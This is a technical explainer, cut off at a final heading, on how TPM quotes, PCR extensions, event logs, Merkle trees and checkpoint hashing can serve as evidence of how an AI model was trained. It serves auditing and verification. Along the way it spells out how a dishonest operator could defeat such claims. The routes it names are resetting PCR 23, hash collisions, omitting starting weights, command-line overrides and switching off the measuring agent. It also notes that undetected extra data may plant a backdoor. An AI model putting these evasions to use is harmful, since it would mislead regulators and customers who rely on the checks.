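# TPM quotes over training configurations and checkpoints: how they are made and what they prove

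## TPMs, registers and quotes: the background

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, firmware component or virtual device that holds cryptographic keys and a small set of registers, and signs statements about what those registers contain. Most server motherboards have one, and administrators mainly use it to find out which firmware and operating system a machine started with. More recently, some developers have used these signed statements as evidence of how they trained an AI model.

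Suppose a company hands over a model, a list of hashes that it says were computed from the training data, and a file signed by a TPM. The company says the signature proves that the model was trained on that data. The operator, here the company, controls the machine used for training. The measuring agent is the software that hashes the training files and passes the hashes to the TPM, and it usually runs on the operator's machine. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a customer, checks the signed file and decides what to believe.

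The company has made a training claim, a statement about how a model was produced. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), such a claim can cover the datasets and their versions, the training scripts and commits, the software environment, the hyperparameters and random seeds, the type of accelerator, the run's start and end times, and the digests of its outputs. Part of the claim is easy to check. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains models and issues a signed bill of materials for them. A verifier uploads a dataset or a model, and the platform hashes it and compares the result with the recorded hash. A match confirms that the file is the recorded one, but not that the training run used it.

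Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that retraining a model is a poor way to check a company's account of its training, because a large run costs too much to repeat and the same code on the same data can yield different weights each time. Graphics processors may add rounded numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and thousands of training steps amplify the small differences that result. Since one changed bit gives a completely different hash, a second run that went exactly as the company described could still fail to match. Aguirre and Millet therefore want trusted hardware to record the run as it happens, and their prototype, AICert, uses a virtual TPM to do so for fine-tuning. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a kind of replay that takes less computation, in which the verifier recomputes particular updates and compares them with signed commitments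 to the weights and the optimizer state. This method also relies on a signed record made during training.

### Hashes and the extend rule

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that matches a digest chosen in advance. A 32-byte digest can therefore identify terabytes of training data, and anyone who has the files can hash them again and compare the result with the original digest.

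A platform configuration register (PCR) holds one digest. Software cannot write a value into it directly. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins a new digest to the old value and stores the hash of the two:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. A register can absorb any number of digests this way without growing. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry consortium's standard for TPMs, allows only one other way to change a PCR, which is a reset. The rules for each type of platform determine which registers can be reset.

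Take a register with starting value Z, often all zeros. Let A be the digest of a job configuration and B the digest of a data manifest, a list of training files with their own digests. The two possible orders give:

- A, then B: H( H(Z || A) || B )
- B, then A: H( H(Z || B) || A )

If the results agree, either the outer hash received the same bytes both times, so A and B are equal, or two different inputs collided. Osborn and Challener (2013), in an introduction to the technology, conclude that a PCR value represents a unique sequence of extensions. They assume a one-to-one hash function, which is impossible with fixed-length output, but their conclusion holds in practice as long as nobody can find collisions.

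Software also cannot set a register to a value of its choice. To get from the current value P to a target T, it would need a digest D for which H(P || D) = T, and with SHA-256 a blind search for one takes on the order of 2^256 attempts. But anyone who knows a register's starting value and the list of digests sent to it can reproduce its final value in another register with the same starting value by sending the same list again. The final value is evidence that a TPM received those digests in that order, but the hash calculation does not restrict who can send them or why.

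### Measured boot and the event log

The original job of these registers is measured boot, in which each stage of start-up extends a PCR with the hash of the next stage before running it. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, lays out the sequence:

1. After power-on the processor runs a first piece of firmware, which extends PCR 0 with its own version identifier and with digests of the rest of the manufacturer's firmware.
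2. Firmware settings go into PCR 1, and code from add-in cards into PCR 2. PCR 7 receives the secure boot policy, meaning the keys and lists that decide which signed code may start.
3. The firmware hashes the operating system's loader into PCR 4. Before it hands over control it also extends PCRs 0 to 6 with a separator, which marks where the firmware's own measurements end.
4. A loader that supports measured boot hashes the kernel before starting it, typically into one of PCRs 8 to 15, the range for the operating system.

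A tampered kernel cannot remove its own digest from the register, because the loader put it there before the kernel ran. Measured boot does not stop the kernel from running and misbehaving, though. The Trusted Computing Group lets a platform enter any state, including an insecure one, and requires only that it report the state accurately. No earlier code measures the first piece of firmware, so the standard counts it among its roots of trust, components that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable", and relies on expert evaluation and the manufacturer's certificates for assurance. The chain of measurements normally stops at the kernel or soon after it, so a training script started hours later leaves no trace in the registers unless something on the running system measures it.

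TianoCore's rules keep clock readings, boot counts and serial numbers out of the PCRs, so two machines with the same firmware, settings and software should have the same PCR values. A verifier can then compare what a machine reports with a reference value, the digest it expects for an approved piece of software.

A PCR value alone is hard to interpret, so the software that extends the register also keeps an event log, which lists the individual digests with a description of each. To check the log, the verifier takes the register's starting value, extends it with every digest in order and compares the result with the value that the TPM has signed. The log can be stored in an ordinary file, because deleting, altering or reordering a digest changes the result. This check protects the digests but not their descriptions. TianoCore's logs can even contain NO_ACTION entries, which the firmware writes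 for the reader's information and never extends into a PCR. A label such as "training data" next to a digest is no more trustworthy than the software that wrote it, unless that software included the label in the data it hashed.

### What a quote contains

A quote is the TPM's signed statement about selected PCRs. The caller names the registers and supplies a nonce, a value that should be fresh for each request. The TPM builds the structure below, hashes it and signs the hash.

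| Part | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Header | A fixed value that opens every statement the TPM generates itself | Separates a quote from outside data signed with the same key |
| Signer | The qualified name of the signing key | Identifies the key and its place in the TPM's key hierarchy |
| Nonce | Data chosen by the caller | Shows that the quote is newer than the request |
| PCR selection | Hash algorithms and register numbers | Shows which registers the quote covers |
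| PCR digest | One hash over the selected values, joined in order | Must match the values replayed from the log |
| Clock | A count of milliseconds, with a flag for possible repeats | Helps to put quotes in order |
| Reset and restart counters | Counts of reboots and of events such as suspend and resume | Reveal an interruption between two quotes |
| Firmware version | A number set by the TPM's maker | Reveals a change in the TPM's own firmware |
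| Signature | Made with the attestation key | Ties all of the above to one key |

The quote contains only the combined PCR digest, so the operator has to send the register values or the event log separately. The verifier then recomputes the digest from them.

The TPM does not interpret the nonce. If the verifier picked it at random, an old quote will contain the wrong nonce and fail the check. If the operator picked it, the quote may have been made at any time in the life of the key.

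The Trusted Computing Group explains the reset counter with a scenario in which a machine attests to a trusted state, moves to an untrusted one, carries out a transaction there, then reboots and attests to a trusted state again. Without the counter, the machine would seem from the two quotes to have stayed in a trusted state throughout. For many attestation keys, the TPM adds a constant offset to the counters for privacy, but a verifier can still compute the difference between the counter values in two quotes from the same key.

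Clock is weaker evidence. Anyone with owner authorization over the TPM can set it forward, and the operator of a training machine will normally have that authorization, so the gap between two Clock readings is a poor measure of how long a run took. Clock may also fall back by as much as 70 minutes after an abrupt loss of power, in which case the flag indicates that values may repeat.

### From the attestation key to the manufacturer

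Anyone can generate a key in software and sign something that looks like a quote. The verifier therefore needs a reason to think that the attestation key, which signs quotes, is inside a genuine TPM and signs only what the TPM itself produced.

The TPM enforces the second condition. An attestation key is a restricted key, which can sign only digests that the TPM has computed. When a caller submits outside data to be hashed, the TPM checks whether the data begins with the header value reserved for the TPM's own statements. If it does, the TPM will not sign the digest with that key, so even an operator with full use of the key cannot sign a fabricated quote.

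For the first condition there is a chain of certificates. Each TPM holds a secret seed from which it derives an endorsement key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half of that key. The endorsement key commonly decrypts and does not sign, so it cannot vouch for the attestation key directly. A certificate authority makes the link with a challenge:

1. The operator sends the authority the endorsement key's certificate and the public part of the attestation key.
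2. The authority checks the certificate and encrypts a secret to the endorsement key, bound to the identity of the attestation key.
3. The TPM releases the secret only if it has the matching endorsement key and if that particular attestation key is loaded.
4. The operator returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The verifier then traces the quote's signature to the attestation key's certificate, and that certificate to the authority that checked the endorsement key against the manufacturer's certificate. This establishes that a genuine TPM signed the quote, but not which machine the TPM belongs to. The standard provides a separate platform certificate for that, in which the platform's maker or another authority vouches that a particular TPM is attached to a particular machine.

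All of this depends on the signature algorithms being sound. The 2019 edition of the standard supports RSA and elliptic-curve keys. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST are unaffected. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) explains that version 185 of the TPM specification adds two algorithms from those standards, ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys. Publication alone does not add them to TPMs built to the earlier edition, so a verifier who wants to rely on a quote for many years should check which algorithm signed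 it.

### Kinds of TPM, and how a TEE differs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the rest of the machine by a slow bus. A firmware TPM is code that runs on the main processor in a special mode, using memory that the hardware prevents ordinary software from accessing. A virtual TPM, or vTPM, is software that serves a virtual machine and is run by either the hypervisor or a protected layer inside the virtual machine. All three take the same commands and return quotes in the same format, so the verifier has to use the certificates to tell which kind produced a quote. A vTPM's registers and keys are only as safe as the layer that runs it. The cloud provider that runs a vTPM typically also vouches for its keys, taking the chip manufacturer's place in the chain.

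Unlike a TPM, which isolates its registers and keys from the computation, a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates the computation itself. Its hardware keeps the host's software, including the operating system or hypervisor, out of a protected program or virtual machine. When a TEE encloses a whole virtual machine, as with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the result is a confidential VM. The processor measures what it loads into the TEE at launch and signs a report on it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a report for a system that scores grant applications. In its design, the processor would measure the inference code, the model weights or a pointer to them, the prompt template and the security settings, then sign the measurement and a nonce with a key that chains back to the manufacturer's certificate authority.

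### What reaches the TPM

The extend command carries a register number and one or more digests, each with the name of its hash algorithm. The host and the TPM interact only through the command interface, so the TPM cannot open a dataset on disk or monitor a computation on a graphics processor. The standard also has commands that have the TPM hash raw data, but the caller still chooses which bytes to send.

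*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an experiment on a software TPM in which a simulated boot extended PCR 3 with a tagged digest that stood in for a model and was not computed from a model file. The experiment then extended a different digest to imitate a swapped model. The signature on the quote was still valid, and the change was detected only because the register no longer matched the reference value. The paper acknowledges the stand-in and names measuring a real model as the next step. But a TPM would have handled the digest of a real checkpoint, the digest of an empty file, or 32 random bytes in the same way. Whether a digest describes the data that a training run read, or the weights that it produced, depends on the measuring agent that computed it, which works outside the TPM.

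## Choosing and hashing what goes into the claim

Before the measuring agent extends a register, someone must choose which files and settings it will hash. Anything left off this list can change without changing the quote. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats a model's weights as the nearly deterministic result of the hyperparameters, the random seed and the sequence of training data. This suggests that an input belongs on the list if a different value would have produced different weights.

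*Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists training claims that cover most of what the rule requires. But the list has no separate entries for the tokenizer or the starting weights, so an operator could follow it exactly and omit both. The compute context (the accelerator type and driver versions) matters mostly to a verifier who wants to rerun part of the training.

### The items one by one

The job configuration sets the architecture, learning rate, batch size, number of steps and data paths. The agent should hash the resolved version, which contains the values the program uses after applying its defaults and overrides. Without the resolved configuration, a verifier cannot tell how long the model trained or how far each batch could move the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer might disguise a suspiciously large change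 in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one it reports.

A commit identifier names one version of the source code, but it does not cover edits an engineer later made on the machine. The digest of the container image, the package of files from which the job starts, covers the installed libraries and often the training script. A tag such as "latest" is no substitute for the digest, because whoever controls the image registry can point the tag to another image. If the claim omits the code, the other digests prove little, because a program given the same configuration and dataset could skip half the records or fetch more from elsewhere.

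The data manifest alone doesn't show how often the run used each file or in what order. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* therefore lists sampling policies alongside dataset versions. C2PA, the industry coalition behind the Content Credentials standard for media files, points out in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order of the data or its division into training and test sets.

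The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that a language model trains on, so changing the tokenizer changes the training data even if the text stays the same. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes the tokenizer separately from the configuration, the architecture and the dataset. Many teams tokenize their data in advance and train on the resulting files. If the manifest lists only those files, the claim also needs a record of the conversion to connect them to readable text.

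Omitting the starting weights leaves the largest gap in the claim. A run on a harmless dataset could begin from a model that had already trained on something else, and every other digest would still be correct. In the extreme case that Choi and colleagues describe, a developer declares the finished model to be the starting point and need not do any training. C2PA treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A digest identifies the base model, but showing how it was made requires an earlier training claim.

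When training starts from scratch, a random seed usually determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Without the seed, a verifier cannot reproduce either. A seed that the operator picks freely is also a weakness, because the operator can search for a convenient starting point or ordering. Choi and colleagues propose to derive the seed from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d_1) || H(d_2) || ... || H(d_a) || r )

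Here d_1 to d_a are the training records, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose in order to run the same dataset more than once. Changing one bit of one record changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the whole order of the data. A verifier who has only the hashes of the records can recompute the seed. The method does not work for reinforcement learning or other training in which the data does not exist beforehand.

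Intermediate checkpoints divide the run into segments that someone can test separately. For these tests, each digest must cover more than the weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) defines a checkpoint by its step count, its weights and any other state needed to continue, such as that of the random number generator. Most large models also train with an optimizer that keeps running averages for every parameter, and a rerun that starts without them will diverge from the original run.

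The digest of the final weights connects the run to a downloadable model. Companies often convert a model to lower precision or merge in an adapter before release, and each step changes the digest. If the claim covers only the last training checkpoint, a customer who hashes the released file will get a mismatch and will not know whether it comes from an ordinary conversion or a different model.

### Canonical encoding and overrides

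A hash function works on bytes and ignores what they mean. A training program would treat these two configurations as the same:

```
{"lr": 0.0001, "seed": 7}
{"seed": 7, "lr": 1e-4}
```

Their digests are completely different, as they would be if one file had an extra space. An honest operator could therefore fail a check because a software update wrote the keys in another order. A canonical encoding prevents this by giving each set of settings exactly one representation. *RFC 8785* defines one for JSON files, with sorted keys and fixed rules for writing numbers and strings. It follows JavaScript's number format, which cannot hold every 64-bit integer exactly, so a long seed should go in as a string.

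The opposite problem is more serious: a file can keep its digest while its effect changes. Many training programs use Hydra, a configuration library, and any key=value argument on Hydra's command line overrides the value in the file. RL4CO's *Hydra Configuration*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, gives this example:

```
python train.py model=pomo model.batch_size=32
```

The command selects another model configuration and changes the batch size to 32 without editing any file. An agent that hashed the configuration files before this run would have the digest of settings that the run did not use. Hydra also composes the final configuration from several sources and saves configuration files in the run's output directory. Hashing a saved, fully resolved copy is better than hashing the original, but the program can still change a value after saving it. The most reliable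 method is for the training program to write out the settings it holds in memory, in canonical form, just before the first step and pass them to the agent. That record also needs to include environment variables that affect training.

### Manifests as Merkle trees

A manifest for a large dataset can run to millions of lines. If the agent hashes it as one file, a verifier who wants to check a single line needs all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains. For four files with digests a, b, c and d:

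root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

To prove that the third file is on the list, the operator supplies the file, the digest d and the value H(a || b). The verifier hashes the file to get c, uses the supplied values to recompute the root, and compares the result with the original root. The proof grows by one digest each time the number of files doubles, so for 2^20 files (about a million) it consists of 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

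Choi and colleagues recommend such a tree for their dataset-dependent seed, so that a developer can reveal only the records a verifier needs. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* applies the idea to training batches. The verifier picks batches after training, the developer hands over their data, and the verifier uses the tree to check whether they are the batches the developer committed to. If the operator sorts the entries by digest, it can also prove that a file is not on the list by showing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. A sorted tree does not record the training order, so that needs a separate record.

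Both parties have to build the tree in exactly the same way. The rules should mark files and inner nodes differently, for example with a different first byte before hashing. Otherwise, someone could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as a data file.

### Why collision resistance matters here

In ordinary software distribution, an honest publisher makes a file, and an outsider who wants to replace it must match its existing digest. With an ideal n-bit hash function, this takes about 2^n attempts. In a training claim, the operator is the party under suspicion and also prepares the files. It can therefore make two versions of a file and adjust both until their digests agree, which takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts. It could then train on one version and show the verifier the other, and the event log and quote would still pass verification.

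With SHA-256, such an operator would need about 2^128 attempts to find a collision, which is infeasible. SHA-1 is weaker, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest after roughly 2^63 computations. Yet an example in C2PA's guidance lists SHA-1 as the algorithm for a model's parameter file, and AICert also uses SHA-1 identifiers. A collision usually requires a few blocks of meaningless bytes in each file, which would stand out in a short text but go unnoticed in an image, a compressed archive or a file of weights. A Merkle tree does not prevent the attack, because two datasets that differ only in a colliding pair of files have the same root.

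### Hashing a file and training on it

Even if the operator has chosen the right items and a sound hash function, the digests describe the files only as they were when the agent read them. A training run may read the same files hours or weeks later, and anyone who can write to the disk can change them in the meantime. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can do harm without bad intent, for instance when a scheduled job refreshes a shared data folder during a run.

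One way to narrow the gap is to hash each record as the training program loads it. Shuffling complicates this because an ordinary running hash depends on the order of its inputs. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes each record as it reaches the graphics processor (GPU) and combines the hashes in a sum that is the same in any order. After one full pass, the sum should equal the digest that the dataset's provider signed. A missing or altered record would change it. PAL*M uses a different order-independent hash for the same purpose. With small batches of images, authentication took 41 percent of the data pipeline's time in *Sentry* on an ordinary processor and 13 percent on a GPU.

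Their design protects a user against tampered downloads, so they assume that the party computing the hashes is honest. A verifier of a training claim cannot assume this about the operator, who could send the TPM false digests. Even when the hashing is honest, a correct sum shows only that the records passed through the loader. The program could discard some of them afterwards, or load other records through a second path that nobody hashes. The verifier can rule this out only by knowing what the program behind the code digest does.

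Choi and colleagues simulated both kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a small language model. In one experiment they secretly added data to a single segment of the run, either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent program code from GitHub. A test that looks for signs of memorization in each checkpoint missed the addition, because a verifier can test only for records it knows about. Rerunning the segment exposed the addition, because the recomputed weights were too far from the reported ones. The memorization test worked well for skipped data and could estimate the missing share from 1 percent of the records. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

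### What hashing a checkpoint costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 27 seconds to hash the 15 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-8B with SHA-256, or 1.8 seconds per gigabyte. The same system hashed a 5.5 GB dataset in about 3 seconds, roughly three times as fast per gigabyte, so the time for the model may include work other than hashing.

Training checkpoints are larger than released models. A common arrangement stores 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, 4 for a more precise copy of them, and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. The total is 14 bytes per parameter instead of 2 for the weights alone, so an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint grows from 15 GB to about 105 GB. In the table below, only the 27 seconds was measured. The other figures are calculated, assuming that time grows in proportion to size.

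| Object | Size | One process | Eight processes | 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 15 GB | 27 s | 3.4 s | 0.5 s |
| With optimizer state | 105 GB | 3 min 9 s | 24 s | 3.6 s |
| Terabyte checkpoint | 1,000 GB | 30 min | 3 min 45 s | 35 s |

The results for one process agree with the times given in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). On an ordinary processor, SHA-256 takes several minutes to hash 100 GB and tens of minutes for models near a terabyte.

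SHA-256 processes a file block by block, and each step needs the previous result, so extra processors do not speed up a single hash. They help if the agent splits the checkpoint into pieces, hashes them in parallel and combines the digests in a Merkle tree, as Gan and Ghodsi did on GPUs. The last column uses their best SHA-256 speedup over an ordinary processor, which was 52-fold on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They used different machines from Chantasantitam and colleagues, so the column gives only an order of magnitude. Their gains with SHA-3 were much larger, up to 269-fold, mainly because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which make its baseline faster.

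Moving the data can take longer than hashing it. Spoczynski and Melara give 32 GB per second for a current connection between main memory and a GPU, so transferring a terabyte takes 31 seconds. During training, the weights are already in GPU memory, spread over many devices, and each device can hash its own share. Hashing them there also removes the interval between saving a file and hashing it. Gan and Ghodsi hashed the 1.6-billion-parameter model in place with 54 MB of extra memory, while copying the weights into one block first needed 8.6 GB.

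The root of such a tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the checkpoint file. The claim therefore has to state the size of the pieces (8,192 bytes by default in *Sentry*), the order of the layers and the number format. If the tree has a digest for each layer, a verifier can also see which layers changed during fine-tuning and which stayed frozen.

### How many checkpoints to hash

An operator may hash every checkpoint, every nth checkpoint, or only the last. If the operator hashes only the last, a verifier can confirm that a given model is the recorded one, but would have to repeat the whole run to test how it was produced. C2PA's guidance accepts provenance for the final model alone if the developer will not release versions based on earlier checkpoints. That is reasonable for the guidance's purpose of tracing one release to another, but it provides only weak evidence of training.

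More digests allow spot checks. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the developer commit to its checkpoints with one Merkle root per epoch, a full pass through the data. A verifier then draws segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the recorded end. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

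1 - (1 - s)^k

To catch a run that is 10 percent fabricated with 95 percent probability, the verifier needs 29 segments, however long the segments are. The frequency of hashing determines what those 29 cost. For a run with 1,000 equally spaced checkpoints, the arithmetic is:

| Checkpoints hashed | Segments | Share of training to rerun for 29 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Every tenth | 100 | 29% |
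| Only the last | 1 | 100%, as a single check |

Longer segments also accumulate more rounding differences, so the verifier has to tolerate larger deviations, which makes a small manipulation easier to hide. But hashing more checkpoints takes longer. At the rate above, one process would need 500 hours to hash 1,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each, and 50 hours to hash only every tenth one. This need not delay training much if the hashing runs in the background or on the GPUs.

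Storage is the harder constraint, since a digest is useless for a spot check once the operator has deleted the checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the burden by drawing segments after each epoch's commitment, so the developer can delete the rest. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They acknowledge that a developer who sees that all the draws have taken place knows nobody will check the rest of the run. They tested only models with up to 500,000 parameters, far smaller than any current language model.

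Random checks are also likely to miss a single bad segment. In the same experiments, the chance of drawing any particular segment was 1.5 to 12 percent. But if the claim includes the digests of each segment's first and last checkpoints, a verifier can compare hashes, without rerunning any training, to confirm that every segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Without this check, a developer could commit to an honest run and submit a model from a different run.

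## Extending the register and taking the quote

Once the measuring agent has its digests, it must choose a register to send them to. A TPM for PCs and servers usually has 24 registers, numbered 0 to 23. The choice matters because ordinary software can reset some of them while the machine is running, which would let an operator erase the record of a training run.

### Which registers software can reset

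The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) sets the rules for each register. The table below follows version 1.07, a release candidate from December 2025.

| PCR | Localities that can reset it by command | Localities that can extend it | Keeps its value through suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | None | 0–4 | Yes |
| 16 (debugging) | 0–3 | 0–4 | No |
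| 17, 18 | None | 2–4 | No |
| 19 | None | 2, 3 | No |
| 20 | 2, 3 | 1–3 | No |
| 21, 22 | 2, 3 | 2 | No |
| 23 (applications) | 0–3 | 0–4 | No |

Locality is a command's privilege level, from 0 to 4, which the TPM determines from the address the command arrives at. An ordinary operating system uses locality 0. Localities 1 to 3 are meant for an operating system started by dynamic launch, which begins a new chain of measurements on a running machine and sets PCRs 17 to 22 to zero. Locality 4 is for the hardware that carries out the launch.

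The TPM enforces the table but does not control who uses which locality. The Trusted Computing Group leaves that to the platform and the operating system. An operator who controls the kernel may therefore be able to send commands at localities 1 to 3, so PCRs 20 to 22 are only as safe as the software that guards access to those localities.

Only PCRs 0 to 15 are suitable for training digests, because ordinary software can extend them and no command can reset them. The specification labels PCR 23 "Application Specific", but any program that can extend it can also reset it, and the same is true of PCR 16. Ordinary software cannot extend PCRs 17 to 22.

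None of the 24 registers has a password. The specification requires an empty authorization value and an empty policy for each one, and a TPM must return an error if someone tries to set either. Any software that can reach the TPM can therefore extend PCRs 0 to 15. A rogue program can add a digest, though it cannot remove one. If nobody logs the addition, replaying the log will not reproduce that register's value until the machine reboots.

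A TPM may also keep several banks, each a complete set of registers for a different hash algorithm. Extending the SHA-256 bank does not change the SHA-384 bank. If the firmware never extends an active bank, that bank's registers stay at their starting values, and software can replay the log of a trustworthy boot into them. The verifier should therefore specify the bank as well as the register numbers.

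### Finding a free register on Linux

The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list maintained by developers of Linux system software, names software that uses each register from 0 to 15. The firmware and early boot code use PCRs 0 to 7. GRUB, a common boot loader, records its commands in PCR 8 and the files it reads in PCR 9. PCR 10 protects the log of IMA, a part of the kernel that can hash files as programs open them. systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, uses PCRs 11, 12, 13 and 15, and a small loader called shim uses PCR 14.

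The registry only describes common practice, so an agent can still extend a register that another program also uses. The UAPI Group warns that this is likely to cause problems, especially if the programs keep separate logs, because a verifier then has to merge them in the right order. An administrator may also have locked a secret, such as a disk key, to the expected value of a register. Once the agent adds training digests to that register, the TPM will not release the secret until the next boot.

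GRUB is the only listed user of PCR 8, so the register should still be at its starting value on a machine that boots without GRUB. If the machine does use GRUB, an agent can add its digests after GRUB's, but the verifier then also needs GRUB's entries from the firmware's log.

### NvPCRs

Poettering (2024), in *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd*, explained that more registers were being built from the TPM's storage because the TPM has too few. This small storage area is divided into numbered indexes, and an index of the "extend" type follows the same rule as a PCR. systemd calls such a register an NvPCR and has supported them since version 259. But anyone with access to the TPM can delete an index and create it again, which resets the register to zero.

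Version 259 of systemd dealt with this by extending each new NvPCR with a secret, called the anchor. Someone who recreated the index without the secret could not reproduce the register's value. But according to that version's documentation, any process with access to both the TPM and the stored secret could replay the register with its own content. An operator with full control of the machine has access to both, so the anchor does not protect a verifier against the operator. The systemd 261.1 manual still lists the files that hold the secret.

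The current documentation from systemd describes a different method. Early in the boot, systemd computes the index's name, a hash of its public attributes and its rule for writing, and records the name in PCR 9. The rule treats the first write differently from later ones:

- For the first write, PCR 11 must have a value that occurs only in the initrd, the temporary system that runs before the main one.
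- After that, any software with access to the TPM can extend the index without further authorization.

When systemd leaves the initrd, it extends PCR 11 again, so the register cannot hold the required value until the next boot. An operator who deletes the index after that can recreate it but cannot make the first write. An index with a looser rule would have a different name from the name measured into PCR 9.

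This method still depends on a signing key, because the rule accepts any PCR 11 value that the key's holder has approved. An operator that builds and signs its own system images could approve a later value and bypass the restriction, so a verifier needs to know who holds the key.

By default, systemd makes NvPCR measurements only on machines that start through its own boot stub. If the TPM runs out of space, systemd skips the NvPCRs with the lowest priority, so the agent should confirm that its register exists before training begins. The TPM's quote command covers only PCRs, so the agent has to use TPM2_NV_Certify to get a signed statement of an NvPCR's contents. The verifier also needs a quote that covers PCRs 9 and 11.

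### One job from start to quote

Suppose a job called job17 runs on one machine and saves three checkpoints. The agent uses PCR 8, which has the starting value Z, 32 zero bytes. For each item, the agent writes a line with the job's name, a label and the file's digest, then hashes the whole line. The configuration entry is:

C = H("job17:config:" || digest of the resolved configuration)

Hashing the line protects the label as well as the digest. systemd's command-line tool for measurements, systemd-pcrextend, works in this way. It takes a string, extends the chosen register with the string's hash in every active bank, and adds an entry to systemd's log:

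```
/usr/lib/systemd/systemd-pcrextend --pcr=8 "job17:config:<digest>"
```

According to the systemd manual, the --graceful option makes the tool report success even if the machine has no usable TPM. A training job should not use it, because on such a machine the run would continue without a record.

With M for the manifest, I for the container image, S and E for the start and end markers, and K1 to K3 for the checkpoints, the register goes through these values:

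```
P1 = H(Z  || C)     configuration
P2 = H(P1 || M)     data manifest
P3 = H(P2 || I)     container image
P4 = H(P3 || S)     start marker
P5 = H(P4 || K1)    checkpoint 1
P6 = H(P5 || K2)    checkpoint 2
P7 = H(P6 || K3)    checkpoint 3
P8 = H(P7 || E)     end marker
```

A full claim would also include entries for the tokenizer, the seed and the starting weights. The start marker closes the list of inputs, so a second manifest after S means the data changed during the run. The end marker should record the number of checkpoints and whether the job finished. Without this marker, a quote taken at P6 would appear to cover a completed run with two checkpoints.

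The agent then asks for a quote. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_quote(1)*, the manual page of a widely used command-line tool, describes the command, which takes a key and a list of registers and writes the signed message and the signature to two files:

```
tpm2_quote -c ak.ctx -l sha256:0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,11 \
  -q <nonce> -m quote.msg -s quote.sig
```

On a machine that boots through systemd's stub, PCRs 0 to 7 and 11 identify the firmware, boot settings and kernel, which the verifier needs in order to judge the agent. The PCR digest in the quote is:

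D = H(PCR0 || PCR1 || ... || PCR7 || P8 || PCR11)

The operator sends the two files and the logs. The verifier replays them as follows:

1. Check the signature and the nonce.
2. Start from Z, extend it with the eight logged digests in order, and obtain P8.
3. Compute the other registers from the boot logs, join all the values in numerical order, hash them and compare the result with D.
4. Hash the available files, rebuild the labelled lines and compare their hashes with the log entries.

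If the operator deletes K2 from the log, the verifier will compute H(P5 || K3) where the TPM computed H(P5 || K2), and the result will not match D.

The log records the order of the digests but not the time between them. A TPM would accept all eight within seconds, after training had finished. The operator can commit earlier by taking an extra quote at P4 and sending it to the verifier before training starts. If the operator later presents a different configuration, manifest or image, the log will not match that quote.

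### What a reset of PCR 23 would hide

Now suppose the agent uses PCR 23, and the operator first trains on a manifest M' that includes data it had promised to leave out. It then resets the register and runs the job again with the permitted data:

```
first run:    Z -> C, M', I, S, K1', K2', K3', E -> P8'
reset:        P8' -> Z
second run:   Z -> C, M,  I, S, K1,  K2,  K3,  E -> P8
```

PCR 23 now has the same value as it would on a machine that had done only the second run. The quote's reset and restart counters have not changed, because the machine never rebooted or suspended. The TPM also counts changes to its PCRs, but that counter excludes PCRs 16, 21, 22 and 23 and is not part of the quote. The operator still has the first model, and if the claim omits the starting weights, the second run could have started from that model.

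The operator cannot return PCR 8 to Z without a reboot, so the second run would start from P8', and the first new value would be H(P8' || C). The operator could make the log match the quote only by including the eight earlier digests, among them M'.

This protection covers only runs that the agent measured. An operator who planned to hide the first run could turn the agent off beforehand, which would leave no trace in either register.

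### Runs that continue after a reboot

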